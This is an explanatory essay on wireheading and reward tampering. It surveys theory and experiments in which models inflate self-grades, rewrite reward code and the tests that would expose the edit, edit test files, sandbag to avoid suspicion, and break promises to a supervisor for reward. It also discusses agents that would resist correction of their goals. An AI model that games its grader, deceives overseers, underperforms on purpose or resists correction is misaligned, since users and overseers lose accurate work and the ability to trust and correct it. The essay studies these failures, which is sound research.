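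They also describe two targets in an agent whose reward depends on what it believes about the world. It might edit the belief stored in its memory, or rewrite the routine that updates its beliefs so that all evidence supports the most rewarding belief. They leave open whether an agent with sound rules for updating its beliefs would have any reason to do either, and their experiments do not cover the question.

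These tests confirm that a reward-maximising planner takes a shortcut when it has one. They don't show how hard it would be to find one in a real machine, because the experimenters put the blue square on the map and the agent knew the position of everything except the dispenser from the start. In Aslanides's setup, the shortcut's reward was about a hundred trillion times larger than the dispenser's, so the tests reveal little about choices between rewards closer in size.

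### Can an agent learn what its reward stands for?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could learn to tamper with its reward through ordinary learning. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, and leave the agent to work out what satisfied them. The agent might conclude that they wanted to send the reward itself. Every reward it receives fits that conclusion, and "no observation can refute that".

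In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. The box is always right, so the example avoids the problem of a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

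The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models make the same predictions, and Cohen regards them as equally correct.

An experiment can tell these models apart. While the box shows 0.6, the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it receives a reward of 1, the distal model is wrong. It will receive a 1, because the machinery calculates reward from the camera's picture. Similar tests further along the chain would favor the wire over the camera and the memory cell over the wire.

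The agent has then correctly worked out what produces its reward. It can also know that people care about the box, but its objective gives it no reason to care about it.

Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the cost.
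3. It does not begin by treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some plan would give it secure control of its reward, and it is likely to find such a plan.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The first four lead the agent to run the experiment and act on the result. The last two concern whether it could keep control of its reward if humans resisted.

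Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler idea than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it records a win". The program would never use a move to test the second idea, which would be hard to test through chess moves anyway. An agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

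The interviewers suggest covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera records unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. Enough complications like this might make the proximal model so unwieldy that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

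The fourth assumption fails for an agent with a short horizon. If the agent cares only about its next five rewards, even a brief experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it. The second assumption can also fail. Cohen has designed a cautious agent to violate it, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

A more basic objection is that the agent isn't after reward at all. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is better seen as something that shapes an agent during training. An interviewer compares this to dog breeding. A breeder who always picks the best performer from each litter will end up with dogs that perform well, and the dogs don't need to know they were selected. Even an agent that works out exactly where its reward comes from might not pursue it, just as a person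 can know that a drug would feel good and decline to take it.

Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. This answer is convincing for an agent that keeps learning its goal from a signal while it works. It is weaker for an agent that learned its goal in training and now uses the score only as a guide, because a fake score would not help it reach that goal.

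The interviewers also ask why designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions according to the sentence's intended meaning, but didn't think it impossible. This reply is now dated, because agents built on language models take their tasks as text. But developers also train these models on rewards, as Cohen points out about ChatGPT, and the task described in the text can differ from what earned reward in training.

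Human evolution may be a counterexample. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can act only on lives people have actually lived. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can correct an agent much faster, because it can test the agent in imagined situations, including ones where an old rule of thumb no longer brings reward. But such training would favor tampering only if it included situations, real or imagined, in which tampering was possible and earned more reward. An agent that never encountered such a situation could keep whatever goal had worked until then.

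## Do today's AI systems seek or tamper with their reward?

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026, first published in November 2025) let two small language models grade their own work, which gave the models a chance to tamper with their reward. Other experiments have used larger models, and some have examined the separate question of whether a model acts for the sake of reward at all.

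### Models that set their own grades

The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, solving single-digit sums, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. After each round, the training algorithm made the model's output more likely if its reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below.

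Africa and Ting compared three setups. In Control, the reward was an outside score for the model's answer. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the outside score. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward. The request for a grade was worded the same in Honest and Selfgrade, so extra grade inflation in Selfgrade suggests that using the grade as the reward caused it.

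A short proof predicts what should happen. Suppose the top grade always earns 1 point, while an honest grade earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return available after action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$Q^*(s,\text{top grade}) - Q^*(s,\text{honest grade}) \;\geq\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

This holds for every discount factor, because writing down a higher number takes no preparation.

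The summaries showed the largest effect. When Llama graded itself for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score of its summaries stayed near 0.05. In Control, the reward and the outside score were both about 0.20. (The outside score measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right.)

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, where a high grade gained the model nothing. Control over the reward therefore added about 0.37 to existing overconfidence. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest. In arithmetic, the models inflated their grades substantially in Selfgrade but not in Honest, though Mistral still got about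 75 percent of its sums right.

Africa and Ting take Mistral's result as a sign that a capable model might get reward both from doing the task and from inflating its grade. But in Selfgrade, a correct sum earned no reward unless it led the model to write a higher grade, so Mistral may have just kept the arithmetic skill it already had.

The Selfgrade models took control of their reward signal, and on summaries the reward was almost unrelated to the work. This is wireheading, but it doesn't show that either model wanted reward. Africa and Ting had connected the grade to the reward themselves, much as Olds gave his rats a pedal, so the models didn't have to find the shortcut. The training algorithm would also have raised the grades whether or not the models had any concept of reward.

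### From flattery to rewriting the reward code

In an older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would tamper with the code that calculated its reward without being trained to. They trained a model from the AI company Anthropic on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws. In the first tasks, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views or overpraising a user's work. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The final test gave the model access to a copy of its reward code, which it had not had in training.

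The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those cases, it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model that had not gone through the training series never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. The tampering was rare, and nobody had rewarded the model for that particular act, but the researchers had built the training series to lead towards it.

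The weight such a result deserves depends partly on whether ordinary training could produce a similar model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes this as one test for models that researchers make flawed on purpose. The flaw should be one that a real model could plausibly acquire.

Anthropic came closer to that standard in November 2025 by using real coding tasks from its own production training. It took a model trained only to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on such tasks, either in a prompt or through invented documents. It then trained the model on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a test program quit early with a code that signals success.

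The researchers expected the model to cheat, since they had supplied the methods, but they did not expect its misbehavior to spread beyond cheating. The model also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its trainers' aims. As a coding agent, it tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

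If the test program is part of the reward process, quitting it early alters the reward signal. If it isn't, quitting early exploits a flaw in the task. Either way, the study shows that a model rewarded for cheating on coding tasks can become untrustworthy in unrelated ways, which is different from showing that a model keeps returning to its reward.

### Hacking a reward and seeking one

We can't infer what a model is acting for from whether it cheats or tampers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses short examples to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward but did not seek it, because it had no concept of a reward. A coding model might consider writing a program that just prints the answers the tests expect, but do the job properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the trick. That model seeks reward without hacking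 it. If it instead uses the trick because it concludes that doing so would score higher, it does both. A model that just solves the problem, without thinking about a grader, does neither.

A model may write the same honest program whether it aims to avoid a penalty from the grader or to solve the problem, so reward-seeking is hard to measure by watching a model work. Asking the model to choose between its grader and its user does not help much either, because capable models often recognise such a question as a test. In one example, a model concluded in its written reasoning that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

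### Teaching a model what its grader likes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and watching whether the model's behavior changes too. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

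They began with three choices of coding style that have no right answer. The first was whether to build a list in Python with one compact line, known as a comprehension, or with a longer loop. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let a program fail at once.

For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, set in a fictional world where the belief was true. One was a script stating that programs with comprehensions passed 96 percent of quality checks. Another was a transcript of a staff meeting that presented double quotation marks as a core value of OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues then trained the model to predict the text of these documents, as in its original training on ordinary text. The documents described only what the grader or some other party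 liked, and never how AI models responded, because the model could have copied any behavior it read about.

Teaching a model one belief at a time failed because the model could infer other beliefs from it. In an early trial, a model already trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started to write comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns its grader likes comprehensions might use them because it assumes that users like them too.

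So Højmark and colleagues taught two opposed beliefs together. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes comprehensions and the developer likes loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, developer: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, developer: comprehensions})$$

The gap is positive when the model sides with its grader and negative when it sides with the developer. The researchers also ran the same comparison between the grader and users, between the grader and invented European laws, and between each pair of developer, users and laws. Before averaging, they converted each share $R$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a share already near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

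To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over the user by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. The trained version had still moved towards the user compared with the original, so the method seems better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at determining whom it favours most.

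### How the choices of o3 shifted

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve ability and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 released to the public. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

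Averaged over all 14, the grader's lead over every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between users, leadership and law changed much less. If the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should also have widened. The grader's lead clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer agent tasks and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

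A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task, so it could finish only by breaking its promise.

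| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

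Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so reading that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Reading that the grader rewards honesty nearly ended the deception. We would expect both results if the model already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks.

Some of the written reasoning also supports this. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that leadership treats any lie as a failure, concluded that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and called its plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. In another, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, so the rates in the table are better evidence.

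Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence of a model making a choice for the sake of reward. The model broke a promise to finish a task but left the scoring alone, so the experiment does not show tampering. It also does not show why the model cared about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's summary, explains that a model may value approval for its own sake or may seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. The difference matters for a reward loop because a model of the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

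The evidence for the rise comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

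This could mean that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, or that the documents did not have their intended effect on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause. The rise in o3 is a strong result about one model, but how far it extends to others is not yet known.

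### Models that edit their tests, and other signs

Two models supplied by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did tamper with their reward. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Because the tests determined the reward, editing them was tampering, not just a clever reading of the task.

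Højmark and colleagues then measured whether the two models had also become more sensitive to their graders. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than editing them. Redwood had independently gained the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster. Tampering and reward-seeking increased together here, although a model could in principle learn to edit test files out of habit without being sensitive to graders in other ways.

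Developers and outside testers have seen related behavior in other models, which Højmark and colleagues collect:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. METR recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model on that test setup. This is exploiting the task, and stealing the answers leaves the scoring intact.
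- Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model was thinking about whoever might judge its work, as well as cheating.
- In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned.
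- Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks that were not, and did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints also opened or searched for the grading script in up to a third of samples. The two checkpoints tested mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss some cases.

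The results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are evidence that the models represent information about their graders. A model could have this information and still do what its user wants. The Fable 5 result also shows that the model used this representation, since suppressing it lowered reward.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) tries to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning and others don't. Teun van der Weij is the lead author, with co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, treats the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training as measurable quantities. They checked it on several models and training setups.

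The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as figuring out what the grader will reward.

A simple calculation, much cruder than the framework, shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model makes 100,000 practice attempts. In one attempt out of ten, it uses a local habit that earns reward only in that environment. In one out of a thousand, it reasons about the grader, which earns reward in every environment. With a single environment, training reinforces the local habit 10,000 times and the reasoning about graders 100 times. If the same attempts are spread across 1,000 environments, each with its own local habit, each habit is reinforced about 10 times, while the reasoning about graders is still reinforced about 100 times because success in one environment strengthens it in all the others.

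The two are equal at 100 environments. If the model starts out ten times less likely to think about graders, they are equal at 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, finds a similar relationship. In it, reward-seeking prevails if the environments are varied enough, however rare it is at the start. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The count leaves out that doing what the user asked also works in almost every environment, so a variety of environments should favor it too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where graders reward something other than what users want. The count also depends on reasoning about graders carrying over from one environment to the next, which may not happen in a weak model.

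The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because they compare more training with less rather than varied training with narrow training. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same amount of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure the grader gap in each copy. Researchers still disagree about whether training usually produces reward-seekers.

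### Has a loop kept itself going?

The closest case so far is a small project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. When asked for this reward, the model was told in half of the 60 runs that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, it was only asked for a grade.

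Unlike the Selfgrade models, this one got no direct reward for giving a higher rating. Training rewarded the rating step only for producing a valid number, then used that number as the reward for the answer. Training therefore favored answers that the model would rate highly, and since the same model did the rating, its standards could drift as its answers changed.

The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced different behavior. Some models claimed human feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to answer "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", praising an answer it hadn't given. That run is very close to a self-referential reward loop, because the model's own words raised its rating, which made those words more likely.

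Even so, Zhong set up the self-rating, and the training program kept it running for 600 steps and then stopped. The model did not build the loop or defend it. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of its design choices separately.

The training method limits how much such a loop can strengthen itself. It compares each answer's rating with those of 15 other answers to the same prompt, so if all 16 receive a 9, the model has no difference to learn from. A similar limit applies in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade runs once every grade is near 1, because no output then earns much more than the recent average. At that point the reward stops strengthening the loop, but it doesn't train the model to leave it either.

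Loops like these have therefore lasted as long as an experimenter kept the training going. None of the experiments above shows a model that set up such a loop by itself and then acted to keep it running. Denison and colleagues' model edited its reward in isolated attempts. Redwood's models consistently edited test files from task to task, but no edit helped secure the next reward. An agent that repeats a failing command isn't an example either, because repeating it brings no reward.

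A lasting loop would also be hard to find in a deployed language model because most such models receive rewards only during training. After release, they have no reward signal to take over. A model can still act on beliefs about what a grader would reward, as the late o3 checkpoint did when it broke its promise in a test that gave it no reward. A model that kept learning from rewards after release, and had access to whatever produced them, would be in a position much more like the cleaning robot's.

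## Would a capable agent leave a loop it can see?

The cleaning robot that has emptied its dustbin onto the same kitchen floor 400 times may have a complete log of what it has done. The argument that it will do so again has four steps:

1. The agent ranks its options by its goal.
2. By that goal, staying in the loop scores higher than anything else the agent could do.
3. Finding out that it is in a loop does not change the scores.
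4. So the agent stays.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows, however clever the agent is. A more intelligent agent predicts better and finds more options, but it still ranks those options by the same goal.

A longer list of options can matter, though. Yampolskiy's (2014) survey of wireheading in machines, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes an "infinite loop of reward collecting", in which an agent finds a simple action that brings immediate reward, repeats it endlessly and never reaches its original goal. Such an agent may be stuck at a local maximum, an option better than everything close to it but worse than something farther away. A more capable agent would find the better option and take it.

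A more capable agent would leave a loop that is a mistake by its own standard, but not one that its goal favors. For the agent at the junction, finishing is worth more than looping when the discount factor is 0.9, so an agent that circles is making a mistake that better planning would correct. When the discount factor is 0.99, looping is worth more, so better planning would still lead the agent to circle. An agent that has fixed its reward signal at the maximum of 1 already has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no plan can beat.

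Step 3 can fail in two ways. The goal might penalise repetition, or the agent might learn something new about consequences from the discovery. If a robot that wants clean floors discovers that it has been looking at an old photograph, it learns that the floors may be dirty, so its scores change. (Whether it could make that discovery is a separate problem.) The dustbin robot's scores don't change, because it had already allowed for everything it learns.

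### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

Step 2 doesn't specify whether an agent that can edit its own goal should judge an edit by its current goal or by the new one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what follows from each choice.

In their model, the agent acts in the world at each step and chooses the utility function it will use from the next step on. Each function gives a score between 0 and 1 to the history so far of the agent's actions in the world and its observations. The agent can change this function in any way at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine would have.

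The three agents differ in how they value an action at step $t$:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have just after step $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an expected value. The label "same" means the agent predicts that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever it edits. The label "changed" means it accounts for how its edits will change its choices.

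Suppose the cleaning robot scores 0.6 a step while it cleans. It could install a new utility function that gives every history a 1, after which it would sit on its charger, and its old utility function would score the dusty flat at 0.1 a step. With γ = 0.99, the three agents value the choice like this:

| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Behavior it expects after the edit | Keep cleaning | Rewrite the goal |
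|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Goes on cleaning | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Goes on cleaning | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Sits on the charger | 60 | About 10 |

The hedonistic agent edits its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than always choosing the function that scores everything 1. Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command to change its utility function instead. The proof also applies to a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own later behavior, so the program makes the edit even though it knows it will stop trying to win at chess.

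A program called Eurisko did something similar around 1980. Douglas Lenat designed it to change its own rules and goals in search of interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of finding it "dead" in the morning. Overnight, it had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko didn't calculate any of the values above, so it only roughly matches the hedonistic agent.

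The ignorant agent is indifferent to edits to itself because it expects them to have no effect on what it does. It may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they assume that its actions can affect only the outside world.

The realistic agent refuses the edit. Suppose the edit would install a successor that acts worse, by the agent's present goal, after some possible observation. Because that observation has a probability above zero, the edit lowers the expected score, and the agent would do better to install a successor without the flaw. Everitt and colleagues repeat this argument at each step to show that every later version of the agent also acts as well as possible by the original goal. The argument doesn't require a ban on self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless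 edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the goal alone. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but it has other optimal policies that wreck the goal. For the realistic agent, every optimal policy leaves the goal alone, but the proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do.

### One agent won't go in, another won't come out

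The realistic agent keeps its goal, but it may still choose a loop if the loop satisfies that goal. Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote that their result doesn't cover a chess agent that leaves its utility function alone and alters the chessboard program to report false wins. If the original goal is "the last reward I received should be high", a realistic agent will keep that goal and take over the reward signal to satisfy it.

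Whether an agent enters or leaves a wireheading loop therefore depends on what its present goal is about:

| Present goal | Outside the loop | Inside the loop and aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | Stays out, because the floors would get dirty | Leaves, because the floors are getting dirty |
| A high reward signal | Enters if this raises its expected return | Stays |

In each case, the agent judges its options by its present goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi who had already swallowed the pill would refuse the antidote.

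The same goes for the robot that rewrote its goal to "the robot is on its charger". The hedonistic robot that now gives everything a 1 is slightly different, because if its new goal scores every future equally, it has no reason either to stay or to leave.

A goal about the world doesn't protect an agent from every loop. "Make dirty rooms clean as often as possible" is about real floors, but it still keeps the dustbin robot in a cycle of dirtying and cleaning. If that robot is a realistic agent, it will also resist when its designers try to correct the goal, because it judges the correction by its current goal and expects a lower score. The same reasoning can keep a robot with a different goal out of a loop.

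### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed in a tweet that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, calls it tongue-in-cheek. The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first considers whether doing a task or getting out of it would be easier.

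Bach was arguing against the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. The best argument for the "theorem" is that doing this would be slow and risky, while editing the paperclip count might take only a moment. A sufficiently capable agent could probably find a shortcut to any reward it planned to earn in the world. If it wants reward, it should take the shortcut, and the delusion box experiments described earlier support that prediction.

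But the "theorem" leaves out the condition that the agent wants reward itself. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from a higher recorded count, however easy to produce. Difficulty doesn't deter an agent either, unless the effort sets back its own goal. The blog post imagines the AI making itself stop caring about paperclips, an edit that a realistic agent would refuse.

A defender of Bach could answer that designers can only write a program that counts paperclips, so the count is the machine's goal, whatever the designers intended. The dispute then depends on whether an agent can have a goal about the things themselves rather than the count.

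### Would rational agents refuse to wirehead?

When Yampolskiy wrote the survey, most researchers believed that an agent able to predict the results of self-modification would refuse to wirehead. Stephen Omohundro, for example, considered a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win. The machine could add 1 to its counter of won games, but it would predict from its internal model that a version of itself that did this would win fewer games. Omohundro wrote that this works if the model correctly represents chess games and winning. That is a strong assumption, because it requires the designers to have already solved the problem a defender of Bach would raise.

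Daniel Dewey gave a similar answer for sensors, which also depends heavily on the utility function being properly designed. An agent that tampers with its camera will have a record of doing so, and a properly designed utility function would then discount the camera's data.

Yampolskiy disagrees with the consensus and calls the problem unsolved for agents above a certain level of ability. One objection is that no agent can predict perfectly. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a real agent has to predict the effects of changing itself. If it judged those changes with 99 percent accuracy and made trillions of such decisions a second, it would make a mistake almost immediately.

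At that error rate, an agent would have an even chance of making at least one mistake in 69 independent decisions. But few of a machine's trillions of decisions would be about editing its goal, and some of the mistakes would be refusals of harmless edits. An agent can also turn down any edit it doesn't fully understand. The objection still matters because an agent that wrongly accepts a wireheading goal no longer has a reason to reverse the edit, whereas it can reconsider a good edit it wrongly refused.

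An agent that wants clean floors has no reason to adopt an easier goal if doing so would leave the floors dirty. This is a reply to another objection, that an agent which fully understands its own design may conclude that its overall purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and could then swap a hard goal for an easy one. Only an agent that already values the future as the hedonistic agent does would want that swap.

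Yampolskiy suggests that some people take drugs because people have no explicit reward function and hold their goals with varying commitment. He calls someone with a goal they would not give up for anything "essentially wirehead proof". His evidence is mostly impressions, such as the claim that people often turn to drugs after they achieve or lose a great ambition. But the idea fits the formal results, because in both cases resistance to wireheading depends on what an agent cares about, not on how intelligent it is.

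### Would understanding change the goal?

Perhaps an agent that understood enough would see that going round a loop is absurd, and that insight alone would change its goal. Loosemore (2014) makes this kind of argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to an AI that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine. It continues even after its programmers tell it that this can't be what they meant.

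Loosemore finds the story incoherent because it requires a superintelligence to treat its conclusion as beyond question, even though the machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and its designers make mistakes. He argues that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak constraints guided its behavior instead of a single rule. He adds that every human-level intelligence we know of works like that.

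This is a good argument against an agent that ignores evidence about facts. If the dustbin robot thought it was helping its owner, a complaint from the owner should make it reconsider. But the robot may have made no factual mistake. It can consistently believe both that its designers wanted something else and that emptying the dustbin will earn the most points. In a passage Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky argues that people who expect the machine to correct itself imagine a "ghost" inside that reads its code and has better motives than the ones in the code.

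Loosemore suggests a separate piece of code that compares the machine's plans with the programmers' intentions. That might well work, but the machine would then leave the loop because it had a second objective, not through intelligence alone.

The more general view behind these replies is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goal, the goal it pursues for its own sake, so a brilliant agent and a dim one could both want nearly anything. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised models such as AIXI and as real machines. If so, a highly intelligent agent could be content to stay in a reward loop for ever. The thesis doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build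 such an agent.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged the use of this thesis in 2021. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, from general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics and whether their goals are worth having. A machine that exceeded us in every field could think about these things too, so they see no reason why it would stop short of questioning its own goal.

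Müller and Cannon see four possible answers: the machine can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything we can, and the last because an agent's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. How often such a machine would reflect on its goals is an open question, but it would rarely revise them when it did.

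An agent deciding whether another goal is better can judge only by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to protect ecosystems instead will therefore compare the options by how many paperclips each leads to, and it will nearly always keep its goal. A wireheading agent deciding whether to care about floors will likewise compare the options by how much reward each leads to.

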